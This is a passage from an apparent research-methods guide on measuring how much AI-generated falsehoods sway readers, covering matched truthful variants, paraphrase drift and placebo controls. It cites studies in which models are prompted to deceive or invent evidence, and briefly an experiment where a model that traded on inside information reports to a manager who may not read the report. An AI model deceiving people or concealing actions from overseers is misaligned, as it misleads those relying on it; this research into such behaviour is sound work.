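Velutharambath and colleagues tested these predictions on texts written by people. Participants argued for an assigned statement and reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, even when the statement was true. Across three collections in German and English, the usual cues had negligible correlations with deception. In some older English collections, the correlations were significant but weak, and cues that correlated with deception in one collection often did not in another.

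The researchers suspect that much of the earlier success came from how people had collected the texts. Some collections take their truthful reviews from real customers and pay other people to write false ones, so the two sets can differ in many ways unrelated to lying. The same could happen in an experiment that takes its false messages from one prompt or model and its honest messages from another.

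Human lying may be a poor guide to how models lie, because lying doesn't tire or embarrass them. Asad and colleagues compared deceptive answers with other answers on two sets of scenarios, DeceptionBench and MASK, that pressure models to mislead without telling them to lie. Another model labelled the answers as deceptive or not. The table gives the average commitment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

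| Model | DeceptionBench: deceptive | DeceptionBench: other | MASK: deceptive | MASK: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Three of the models claimed less commitment when they were deceptive, though for GLM the gap was small. GPT-OSS showed the opposite on DeceptionBench and almost no difference on MASK, but it produced fewer than 30 usable deceptive answers on each. The deceptive and other answers also came from different scenarios, so differences in subject may explain part of each gap. Human readers noticed little difference in how confident the answers sounded, rating those they considered deceptive at 7.44 out of 10 and the rest at 7.85.

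The average probability a model assigned to each token it wrote, which is closely related to perplexity, also differed little. On DeceptionBench, it was 0.559 in Qwen's deceptive answers and 0.583 in its others. But that average includes the model's private reasoning, so it is an imperfect measure of the prose a reader would see.

The wording of a prompt can affect how a model writes falsehoods more than any natural tendency does. On a third set of scenarios, Asad and colleagues compared Qwen's honest answers with its answers to the same scenarios when told to be wrong. Commitment was 0.54 lower than in the honest answers when Qwen was told to state a plain falsehood, and 0.35 lower when it was told to make the falsehood appear honest. When it was also told to express the highest confidence it could justify, commitment was 0.03 higher. No standard correction for the style of false answers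 could therefore work for all three prompts.

Even if false and honest messages were alike on average, a particular set of them might not be, because the two messages in a pair can differ widely in length, as in Danry and colleagues' experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every extra 50 words raises belief by 4 points, and that the difference in length within a pair averages zero with a standard deviation of 60 words. In a set of 10 pairs, the average difference will typically be about 60/√10, or 19 words, in either direction. That would bias the comparison by about 1.5 points, compared with a total effect of falsehood of 2 points in the bridge example.

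With human receivers, expressed confidence is the most important feature to hold fixed, because it strongly affects belief and a small change to the prompt can alter it greatly. Next come length, the number of reasons, and how often the message repeats its claim. There is also good evidence for matching technical vocabulary, though it comes from smaller samples. The evidence on tone and register is the hardest to interpret. Keeping the formatting identical takes almost no effort. With model receivers, this ranking is much less certain, so it would be worth varying each feature in a pilot test, using claims that the model can't check against its training data.

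## How is the truthful variant written?

Researchers can write a truthful variant by editing the false message, or they can generate both messages from scratch. To compare the methods, take an invented message that is false in two details:

"Engineers inspected the Mill Street bridge in March 2024. They found no cracks, so the bridge is clearly in good condition."

The town's records show that engineers inspected the bridge in March 2019 and found two cracks. The message has 21 words, no hedges and three claims: the date, the absence of cracks and the bridge's condition.

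### Replacing only the false details

The simplest method is to replace each false name, number or date with the true one. Here that means changing two words:

"Engineers inspected the Mill Street bridge in March 2019. They found two cracks, so the bridge is clearly in good condition."

The length, order and certainty stay the same, but the last claim no longer follows from the one before it, and the records don't support it. Readers might distrust this version because it is incoherent, a flaw the false original doesn't have.

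Replacement works best for short factual statements in which nothing else depends on the false detail. A model can make the replacements in bulk. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for the reverse task, turning true statements into false ones by replacing one name and keeping every other word. One of its examples changes "Paris is the capital city of France" to "Athens is the capital city of France". Another changes the location of the 1896 Summer Olympics from Paris to Athens, which makes a false statement true because the games were held in Athens. Someone therefore has to check every replacement.

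### Asking a model to correct the message

For longer messages, a researcher can ask a model to make the text true and change nothing else. Reber and colleagues used instructions of this form to change the sentiment of film reviews. They recommend reading the results and making the instruction more specific over several rounds. An instruction to make a message true should also supply the facts, since a model told only to "make this true" would have to guess details such as the date of an inspection.

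Suppose the researcher gives the model the two entries from the records. A first attempt might read:

"Engineers last inspected the Mill Street bridge in March 2019. They found two cracks, so the bridge may need repairs, although the cracks could be minor."

This version is coherent, but it has 26 words, two hedges ("may" and "could") and five claims. The word "last" adds a claim that nobody has inspected the bridge since, and the remark about minor cracks is new. If the researcher asks again for exactly three claims and no hedges, the model might write:

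"Engineers inspected the Mill Street bridge in March 2019. They found two cracks, so the bridge clearly had some damage."

Models can also change too little of a text. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a reviewer gives a film "a 2 instead of a 1" out of kindness and calls it the worst movie. The model's rewrite calls it the best movie but leaves the score at 2.

Dividing the work into stages can help. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a model inserted reasoning errors into research papers. The results improved substantially when the researchers split the task into several calls, each producing an intermediate result and an explanation. Annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's reasoning as intended, but only 79.4% were minimal. To correct a false message, a researcher could ask the model to list the claims, correct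 the false ones, and then put the corrections into the text, all as separate steps.

Writing the truthful variant by correcting a false message leaves the original unchanged, so this method suits studies of messages that a model actually sent. Its main weakness is that the correction can introduce unrequested changes, some of which a second rewrite can cancel out.

### Writing both messages from one outline

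A shared outline fixes the important features before anyone writes a sentence. The researcher decides on the number and order of the claims, the level of certainty and the length, then fills the outline once with false details and once with true ones. For the bridge, the outline could be the date of the inspection, the number of cracks and what they showed about the structure, with no hedges and 20 to 24 words. A model might write this false message from it:

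"In March 2024, engineers inspected the Mill Street bridge. Their inspection found no cracks, a clear sign that the structure was undamaged."

And this truthful one:

"In March 2019, engineers inspected the Mill Street bridge. Their inspection found two cracks, a clear sign that the structure was damaged."

| Version | Words | Claims | Hedges | Do the records support every claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
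| False original | 21 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Details replaced | 21 | 3 | 0 | No, not the good condition |
| First correction | 26 | 5 | 2 | No, not the remarks on repairs and severity |
| Second correction | 20 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Outline, false | 22 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Outline, truthful | 22 | 3 | 0 | Yes |

The two outline messages differ in only three words. A model that writes the two messages separately will often vary the phrasing more, so the researcher still has to count the differing words. The outline method suits studies that need many pairs with the same structure. Its drawback is that the researcher partly writes the false message, so it may not resemble what a model would write on its own.

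In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) used a looser version to build a set of 10,278 misleading passages. For each question, a model wrote one false fact and rewrote it in eight styles, such as rumor, satire and clickbait. For the honest controls, it wrote a true fact and rewrote it in the corresponding styles, aiming for the length of the false passage. The model was told to keep everything in the controls truthful, but model judges found that between 2% and 16% of them, depending on the group, contradicted the right answer.

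The false passages had problems too. One question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855, and the answer is Cambodia. The supposedly false passage describes a cultural exchange between Vietnam and the country with code 856, but doesn't assign 855 to the wrong country. For factual questions like this, both judges agreed in only 26.9% of cases that the passage contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one. Researchers therefore have to check that the false message is false as carefully as they check that the honest one is true.

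### Giving a model parallel prompts

A researcher can also give a model two prompts that differ only in the side it must take. Costello and colleagues did this in most of their experiments on conspiracy theories. In both prompts, they told the model to argue as a confident expert, to persist if the conversation went off topic and to invent evidence if that helped. This method is useful for conversations, where each message depends on the receiver's last reply, so there is no finished text to edit.

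Parallel prompts keep the instructions the same, but the messages can still differ in their style of argument. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had models argue for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions and compared the arguments. When a model defended a wrong answer, its odds of using mathematics were 62% lower and its odds of appealing to a general principle were 36% lower. It was also more likely to acknowledge the other person's point of view before disagreeing. Any of these differences could affect belief, so comparing the two sides does not isolate the effect of falsity.

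Assigning a model to argue for the true side does not guarantee true messages. Jones and colleagues found false statements in 7% of conversations where the model argued for the right answer, compared with 94% where it argued for the wrong one. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The model repeatedly overstated how tall Mount Everest would be at that scale, in one case giving 0.15 mm instead of about 0.04 mm.

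The delivery instructions also need to be the same for the truthful and deceptive variants. Asad and colleagues asked for persuasive delivery with both honest and false content, but asked for the highest possible confidence only with false content. The answers written with the confidence instruction therefore have no honest counterpart.

### Keeping the conclusion and allowing only true statements

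The methods described so far usually produce opposing variants. To write a same-conclusion variant, the researcher keeps the conclusion but uses only accurate evidence. Instructing a model to be accurate may not be enough. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

In a stricter procedure, the researcher collects true facts that favor the conclusion, checks them, and lets the model use only those. This also shows early whether enough such facts exist. The records on the Mill Street bridge don't support the claim that it is in good condition, so the researcher would have to find another favorable fact, such as a recent repainting.

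This method keeps the side of the argument the same but not the strength of the evidence, and it can lead a model to switch sides, as GPT-4o sometimes did. It suits studies of how much a sender gains from being allowed to lie.

### Changing a model's internal features

A newer approach changes the activity inside a model while it writes. Feldman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into many features, some recognizable as topics or habits of speech. They strengthened one feature at a time, in 25 steps, as the model wrote comments on 300 texts from each of three collections. They then measured how strongly the feature appeared in the comments and had another model rate their coherence from 0 to 3. Features in the models' middle layers gave the best combination of control and coherence.

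They describe this kind of steering as rarely "surgical", because strengthening one feature tends to shift related ones. Steering also supplies no facts, so strengthening a feature would not give the model the date engineers inspected the bridge. For now, it seems better suited to varying a message's tone, or perhaps to adjusting the certainty of a truthful variant, than to correcting a false message.

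A model's internal activity can also help after the texts are written. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a method by Imai and Nakamura in which a model produces or reproduces the texts that people read. The researchers then use the model's internal representation of each text to estimate the text's effect.

### Accepting or rejecting a pair

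All of these methods produce some bad pairs. A fixed procedure for deciding which pairs to keep stops researchers from choosing the ones they happen to like. The limits given here are examples, and a pilot test can show which features need tighter ones.

1. Before writing anything, set the limits. For example, word counts must be within 10% of each other, the numbers of claims, hedges and boosters must be equal, and the model gets five attempts.
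2. List the factual claims in both messages, leaving out opinions and advice.
3. Check each claim against records or other evidence. The truthful variant passes only if the evidence supports all its claims. The false message passes only if the evidence contradicts the claim under study.
4. Check that each message argues for the conclusion it is supposed to support.
5. Count the words, claims, hedges and boosters, and compare them with the limits.
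6. If the pair fails, generate it again with the same instructions. Keep the first version that passes, not the most appealing of several.
7. If nothing has passed after the last attempt, discard both messages.
8. Log every failure, with its texts, topic, number of attempts and reason for rejection.

Among the bridge messages, the version with replaced details fails at step 3 because the records do not support its last claim. The first correction also fails at step 3, and would fail at step 5 because it is 24% too long. The second correction is 5% shorter than the original and passes.

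Costello and colleagues automated the second and third steps. One model extracted specific factual claims, a classifier kept those concrete enough to check, and a model with web access scored each from 0 (false) to 100 (true). They counted a claim as false if it scored below 40. A truthful variant needs a higher cutoff, since a claim that scores 45 is still doubtful. The checker will also make mistakes, and sometimes it gives no usable verdict. One of Becker and colleagues' judges left 8% to 14% of passages unjudged because the researchers' software couldn't read its output. It is best to decide in advance whether such cases count as failures.

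Extra attempts cost little. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have a model rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results. Checking the claims will probably cost more.

When a truthful variant fails, discarding both messages keeps the topics the same in the two groups. Discarding only the truthful variant would leave the false group with topics missing from the truthful group. Feldman and colleagues applied a similar rule in their simulations. They kept the versions of a source text only if at least one showed the feature strongly and at least one showed it weakly.

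### How discarded pairs can bias the set

Discarding whole pairs keeps the comparison fair for the pairs that remain, but the remaining pairs may not represent the false messages the researcher started with. The most persuasive falsehoods could well be the hardest to match, because a model can invent an eyewitness, a leaked memo or an exact figure, and there may be no true detail as vivid to replace it.

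In a hypothetical example, a researcher starts with 100 false messages. Compared with honest variants, the 80 that contain dull errors raise belief by 2 points more, and the 20 that contain vivid inventions raise it by 12 points more. The average effect is 4 points. The researcher finds acceptable honest variants for 76 of the dull messages but only 4 of the vivid ones. The average effect in the remaining 80 pairs is (76 × 2 + 4 × 12)/80 = 2.5 points, so discarding a fifth of the messages has reduced the average by more than a third.

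Matching texts on length alone can noticeably change which ones remain in the sample. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which tests a way of generating arguments from structured templates, paired arguments whose lengths differed by no more than five characters. One comparison started with 250 of the paper's own arguments, averaging 862 characters, and a rival set that tended to be longer. Only 100 of the 250 could be matched, and those averaged 940 characters. The two matched sets were almost identical in length, but shorter arguments were underrepresented.

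Selection can also raise the measured effect. Becker and colleagues used, in the experiments where models debated each other, only false passages that had passed their judges. When they tested single models on two-choice questions, these passages lowered accuracy three to seven times as much as the rejected ones. On moral questions, for example, a Llama model's accuracy fell by 57 percentage points with the passages that passed and by 14 with those that were rejected. Much of that gap is probably legitimate, since a passage that doesn't contradict the right answer is a poor test of falsehood. But the larger figure applies only to the minority of passages that passed.

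A researcher can use the log to look for this problem by showing the discarded false messages to a separate group of receivers and comparing the resulting belief shifts with those from the retained ones. If the discarded messages are much more persuasive, the retained pairs probably understate the effect of falsehood, although style could also cause a large shift.

A better remedy is to write honest variants by hand for a random sample of the failures. In the invented example, the 20 discarded messages have an average effect of 10 points. If the researcher matches a random 10 of them by hand and counts each pair twice, the estimate should return to about (80 × 2.5 + 20 × 10)/100 = 4 points. Some falsehoods may have no honest counterpart that even a person could write, and the result can't apply to those.

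### When a model refuses or hedges on one side only

Many models write honest messages readily but resist writing false ones. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four models the same instruction to promote conspiracy theories. Three complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, but GPT-5.2 complied in only 21.4%. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by an average of 14 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince. A researcher who never read the conversations might have concluded that GPT-5.2's falsehoods backfired, even though most of its messages weren't false.

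Models' resistance to arguing a false position can be concentrated in a few topics. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, models gave up their assigned position in 8.0% of conversations where it was false, but in only 1 of 1,467 where it was true. Nearly half of these concessions came from one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The model had to argue that the starter reaches half its tenth-day size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9, and it gave up 54% of the time. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions.

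Searching for explicit changes of mind found only 30% of the conversations in which a model failed to argue for its assigned answer, since some models never took up that position. Hedging is even harder to notice. If a model calls its false claim speculative but states the true one plainly, the truthful message has the advantage of sounding more confident. The limit on hedges is meant to catch such pairs.

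A model told to deceive sometimes fails to produce a false message. If researchers keep these failures, the experiment measures the effect of the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model follows it. Dropping only the failed messages limits the deceptive side to topics on which the model produced a falsehood, while the truthful side still covers every topic. Dropping both messages in each failed pair avoids this imbalance but narrows the set of topics.

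With single messages, all of this happens before anyone reads them, so it can't make one group of receivers more resistant than the other. In a conversation, the receiver may have caused the model to fail. Models defending a false answer gave up in 11.0% of conversations with people who initially disagreed with the answer, and in 2.6% with people who initially agreed. Dropping those conversations may remove some of the most stubborn and best-informed people from the false side only.

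Jones and colleagues warn that such exclusions are "not neutral". In a sample of 677 conversations, models were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Removing 12 conversations with concessions shrank the estimated advantage by about a fifth and left it slightly short of statistical significance. Jones and colleagues treat the smaller estimate as a lower bound on the advantage truth would have if models never conceded.

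Costello and colleagues found a partial solution for conversations. For each one, they recorded whether the model had followed its instruction and whether it would have followed the opposite one. This let them limit the comparison to conversations in which the model would argue either side. In the experiment that required accurate arguments, 740 of 818 conversations qualified. They judged compliance from the model's first substantive reply, so participants had little chance to influence it.

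Researchers can also use a more compliant model. GPT-5 made no concessions in 702 of Jones and colleagues' conversations, partly because they had removed the most troublesome questions. But it also flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, so a researcher who changes models should regenerate the truthful messages along with the false ones.

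## How does rewriting change more than it should, and can the error be cancelled?

Limits on word counts and hedges catch some of the unrequested changes in a truthful variant, but a model can also alter a text in ways that nobody thought to measure. Paraphrase drift, the build-up of such changes as a model rewords a text, can bias the comparison because one group of receivers usually reads the original false message while the other reads a rewrite. If the rewrite is smoother than the original, readers may find the truthful message more convincing for that reason alone, which makes the effect of the false content look smaller than it is. A blander rewrite makes the effect look larger than it is.

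### What a single rewrite changes

Typos are the simplest case. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o corrected nearly all the typos in the texts it rewrote, whatever the instruction was.

Changes in certainty are harder to notice. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Another model judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. Between 37.5% and 64% of the scientific paraphrases differed in certainty from the original, depending on the model. Across all the rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For instance, one radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of the scan, but the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

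People disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, so any single judgement means little. But the judge model's ratings agreed with the average human rating better than a typical human rater's did.

Better instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the level of certainty, the share of altered scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the errors partly cancel in the average over many messages, but the individual pairs are still mismatched. Larger models were not reliably better. On radiology sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 altered the certainty of 27.4% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 altered 29.1%. Making a model always choose its most likely next word, which researchers often do to get reproducible texts, increased the distortion.

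Models also push different writers towards the same tone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, in response to an expert's comments. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own essays in response to the same comments, their use of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

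One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku was asked to correct only the grammar, but it removed "perhaps" from the conclusion and reversed the reason for it, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

When drift is uniform, meaning that a model changes every text in much the same way, a researcher may at least be able to subtract the change.

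### Drift over several rewrites

A truthful variant may be rewritten several times before it passes the checks, and later rewrites can add to the drift. Belem and colleagues found that the certainty of scientific sentences changed sharply in the first paraphrase, then stayed roughly level through the fifth. In radiology sentences, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, so there were more hedges to lose. This may explain the continued rise, but the researchers did not establish that it was the cause.

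Rewriting can also remove detail gradually. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) describes notes that were rephrased five times, each time from the previous version. Later versions were just as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but less useful for assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on finer details. A truthful variant that has lost such details may be less persuasive for that reason.

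One way to measure drift is a round trip, in which a model makes an edit and then reverses it. Any difference from the original is an error. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, ran round trips with 19 models on documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers and recipes. After one round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 96.8% of the content and GPT-4o had preserved 45.6%. After ten, they had preserved 80.9% and 14.7%. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o for their rewrites.

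These were demanding edits to documents of several thousand tokens, such as splitting a ledger into separate files and merging them again. Correcting two facts in a paragraph should do much less damage. A good round-trip score doesn't show that the edit worked, since a model that changed nothing would score perfectly, so Laban and colleagues had to check separately that the models had attempted the edits.

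### Rewriting twice

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, assumes that drift will happen and is meant to cancel it. The researcher compares two rewrites instead of a rewrite and an original.

1. Ask a model to make the false message true and change nothing else. The result is the truthful rewrite.
2. Ask the same model to make the truthful rewrite false again and change nothing else. The result is the restored false message.
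3. Measure belief after each of these two messages, using separate groups of receivers.
4. Subtract belief after the truthful rewrite from belief after the restored false message.

Let Re(*y*, *w*) be a rewrite of the text *y* that is false if *w* is 1 and true if *w* is 0. With *B* for belief after reading, as before, the ordinary estimate and the corrected one are:

- Single-rewrite gap = average of [*B*(*y*) − *B*(Re(*y*, 0))]
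- Double-rewrite gap = average of [*B*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *B*(Re(*y*, 0))]

If the original message is honest, the model first rewrites it to be false, then rewrites that version to be true again. The double-rewrite gap is still belief after the false rewrite minus belief after the true one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that receivers start at 50 and that the truthful rewrite is a same-conclusion variant, so every message pushes belief upwards.

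| Message | Average belief after reading |
|---|---|
| Original false message | 70 |
| Truthful rewrite | 62 |
| Restored false message | 65 |

Comparing the original directly with the truthful rewrite gives a gap of 8 points. Comparing the restored false message with the truthful rewrite gives the corrected gap, 65 − 62 = 3 points. The original and the restored message make the same false claim, so the 5-point difference between them came from rewriting.

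This works only if the restored message makes the same claim, so the instruction in step 2 should supply the original false details.

An example from Reber and colleagues, who were measuring how much a reward model favors positive sentiment, shows the effect of the correction. The writer of the original answer didn't understand the term "task rabbit" and asked what it meant. When asked to make this more positive, GPT-4o explained what the service was. When asked to make the result more negative, it kept the explanation. The three versions scored 0.077, 0.108 and 0.094, so the single-rewrite gap was 0.031 and the double-rewrite gap was 0.014. More than half of the apparent benefit of positive sentiment seems to have come from answering the question.

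### Why the error cancels

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model that always fixes typos satisfies this, because it fixes them whether it is making a message true or false. The second is that the effect of those changes simply adds to the effect of the property under study.

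The argument takes only a few lines. Write belief as *c* + *e*, where *c* depends on whether the content is true or false and *e* depends on the wording that a rewrite may disturb. Then:

- Restored false message: *c*(false) + *e*
- Truthful rewrite: *c*(true) + *e*

If *e* has the same average in both lines, subtracting leaves *c*(false) − *c*(true), the effect of the false content. No model has rewritten the original message, so its *e* is different, and comparing the original with the truthful rewrite leaves part of the error in the result.

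Reber and colleagues tested this on a property that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to those that did. One review, which began "It wsa great to see", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant ("Great to see") and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel ("It was great to see"), the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite gap for this review is −2.0, which would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score, and the double-rewrite gap is zero.

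As the researchers added typos to a larger share of the words, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased, and so did the naive estimate, which simply compares the original reviews. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Double rewriting had a smaller advantage in another test, on whether a review's length affects a sentiment classifier. The single-rewrite estimate was also near zero there, though it drifted as the researchers made longer reviews more likely to be positive.

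All these tests used scores from models. Reber and colleagues did not test RATE on receivers' beliefs, where it could perform differently for two reasons. Each person should read only one version of a text, so chance differences between groups add noise. Belief also has a ceiling, and near it the effects of wording and content no longer simply add together.

### Where the cancellation fails

Suppose the model adds hedges when it makes a message true, perhaps because the true evidence is weaker, and removes them when it makes the message false again. If the hedges lower belief by 3 points in the example with beliefs of 70, 62 and 65, they account for the entire corrected gap, and the false content added nothing. With an opposing variant, hedges would instead make the gap smaller, because they would weaken the truthful message's case against the claim.

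Belem and colleagues found that four of their five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences. A model asked to make a hedged truthful rewrite false may therefore also remove the hedges, even if truth has no effect on how it hedges. Reassuringly, the researchers found no meaningful correlation between a model's belief in a scientific claim and how it altered the claim's certainty, but those models were paraphrasing, not correcting errors.

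Rewriting a message back can also make it stronger than the original. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, vegetables described as "popular choices" became "unpopular choices" and then the more enthusiastic "unique and exciting options!" A restored false message could similarly be more emphatic than the original, which would inflate the corrected gap.

Even if rewriting has the same effect in both directions, the restored false message has been rewritten one more time than the truthful one. This matters little if all the drift happens in the first rewrite, as it mostly did in the scientific sentences, but it matters more if drift keeps building up, as it did in the radiology sentences. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, texts settled into a two-step cycle in which each version resembled the one two rounds earlier.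 If that cycle begins early, a text's first and second rewrites will tend to differ in wording, and the difference may not cancel.

Reber and colleagues suggest comparing the scores of the originals with those of the twice-rewritten texts. A difference, such as the 5 points between 70 and 65, shows that drift occurred, but not that it was the same in both directions. To check whether it was, a researcher can compare the truthful rewrites with the restored false messages on length, hedges, boosters and tone. If the truthful rewrites average 1.4 hedges and the restored messages 0.2, the first assumption has failed. If every truthful rewrite has hedges and no false message does, statistical adjustment can't correct for the difference. This is a version of the problem that Feldman and colleagues describe for embeddings.

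### Placebo edits

A placebo edit rewords a message without changing its meaning or truth, so it directly measures the effect of editing. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions where gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. They also tried leaving the gender alone and paraphrasing one sentence. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the gender swap and 14.1% of the time after the paraphrase, which was not a significant difference. For a larger model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the smaller model's 14.9% would have looked like gender bias.

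The placebo has to change about as much of the text as the targeted edit does. On one question about whether patients could manage their condition at home, a model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens each targeted edit changed and asked a model for a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within 0.5 percentage points. The model had up to 50 attempts. If none succeeded, the researchers normally kept the closest one that didn't change too much.

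They then used a paired test. For each prompt, they measured how far the model's answer probabilities moved after the targeted edit and subtracted how far the probabilities moved after the paraphrase. They used a one-sided t-test to test whether the average difference was greater than zero. With pairing, if the model is unstable on a prompt, the instability affects both measurements equally.

With this baseline, Yang and colleagues reanalysed a study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of two models, four kinds of edit, three questions and five measures. Only 5 remained significant after correction for the number of tests, all involving the smaller model and edits that added expressive language, such as exclamations. The study had only 100 patient descriptions, so the other effects may have been real but too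 small to detect.

Yang and colleagues' main test compares the size of changes and ignores their direction, but a belief experiment should keep the plus and minus signs. Suppose that paraphrasing raises belief by 5 points for half the messages and lowers it by 5 for the rest, while correcting the facts lowers it by 3 points every time. The test would miss the effect of the corrections because the paraphrases cause larger changes, even though those changes average zero. Yang and colleagues kept the signs in a separate analysis of professional biographies. Switching a biography's gender rarely changed whether a model called its subject a professor or a nurse, but switching it to female consistently shifted the model's probabilities towards nurse.

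Matching the share of tokens changed is also difficult for short messages and large edits. In a message of 25 tokens, each token is 4% of the text, so a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points requires changing exactly the same number of tokens. When edits were very large, the paraphrasing model often couldn't change enough tokens without altering the meaning. Where the targeted edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases were within the tolerance, and the rest changed too little. A placebo that changes too little makes the targeted edit look more effective than it is, which is another reason to correct false messages with as few changes as possible.

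Researchers also need to check the placebo edits. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of model judges, notes that rewrites meant to preserve the main content can accidentally change it or unintentionally alter other features. The paper concludes that checks needn't remove every error but should keep errors small relative to the intended signal. That requirement is strict when the effect of falsity may be only 3 points. A reworded false message that has accidentally become vague, or even true, would make the effect of rewording look larger than it is.

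### Irrelevant clauses of matched form

A paraphrase is a good control when a correction replaces words. If the false message adds a clause, a better control is an irrelevant clause of about the same length and grammatical form. Shkolnikov used this method in an experiment where a model had traded on inside information and then reported to its manager, Amy. Some versions of the prompt varied what records Amy had of the trade, and others varied whether she would read the report. The control versions added a clause of similar form about the quarterly figures. These figures had no bearing on the trade, so any change in the model's answers after that clause would have to come from the extra language.

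The experiment was inconclusive. The first run failed its checks on whether the model had taken in the conditions, and later the model did not properly distinguish the version in which Amy had partial records from the others. These were problems with the clauses under study, so they don't count against the control, but the experiment doesn't show that the control works either.

In the bridge example, suppose the false message ends with "and the inspector's report is on file at the town hall", but no such report exists. The control version could end with "and the minutes of the spring meeting are on file at the town hall", if that is true. This control isn't perfectly neutral, since mentioning official records might make the whole message seem better informed. Length matters too. When Yang and colleagues used a fixed irrelevant sentence as their baseline, changes of style had many significant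 effects, but most of these disappeared when the baseline was paraphrases of more comparable length.

### Combining a placebo arm with a truthful arm

The simplest complete design has three groups of receivers for each false message. One group reads the original, another reads a placebo edit that is still false, and the third reads the truthful rewrite. The same model should write both edits from the original, with the same instructions about style. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) uses similar logic to study AI systems that review manuscripts. It compares two rewrites of the same manuscript with opposite rhetorical slants, so any effect of rewriting alone is common to both.

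Two more arms would show whether a further rewrite matters. The table extends the earlier example, again with invented numbers.

| Message | True or false | Rewrites | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original false message | False | 0 | 70 |
| Placebo edit of the original | False | 1 | 66 |
| Truthful rewrite | True | 1 | 62 |
| Restored false message | False | 2 | 65 |
| Placebo edit of the truthful rewrite | True | 2 | 61 |

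Rewording the original lowers the result by 4 points (70 − 66). The effect of false content is 4 points both between messages rewritten once (66 − 62) and between messages rewritten twice (65 − 61). RATE's estimate of 3 is slightly too low because it compares a message rewritten twice with one rewritten once, and the extra rewrite lowers the result by a point. If the once-rewritten and twice-rewritten pairs had shown different effects, the researcher would have had reason to suspect that drift depends on direction or that wording and content interact.

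The first three arms are enough for most experiments. For each message, the researcher subtracts the average belief after the truthful rewrite from the average belief after the placebo edit, then applies the paired test to these differences. The researcher should also report the gap between the original and the placebo edit, because it shows how large an error a study without a placebo arm would have made.

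An ordinary placebo edit can't remove an error that occurs only when the model corrects facts. If corrections add hedges and paraphrases don't, the 4-point gap between 66 and 62 still includes the effect of the hedges. The researcher can write the truthful rewrite first and then give the placebo edit the same side effects. If the correction added two hedges and removed four words, the placebo edit should do the same while keeping the false claim. If readers of this hedged false message finish at 63 instead of 66, hedging accounts for 3 of the 4 points and the false content for 1.

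## What still differs when the wording matches?

The two bridge messages written from a single outline match in length, hedges and style. But the truthful one reports two cracks found in 2019, so a resident who reads it learns that the bridge has damage. The resident may also infer that nobody has looked at the bridge for years and that the writer is willing to report bad news. Any of these could affect belief. A difference that remains after matching and could explain the gap in belief is called a residual confound.

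### Differences that survive matching

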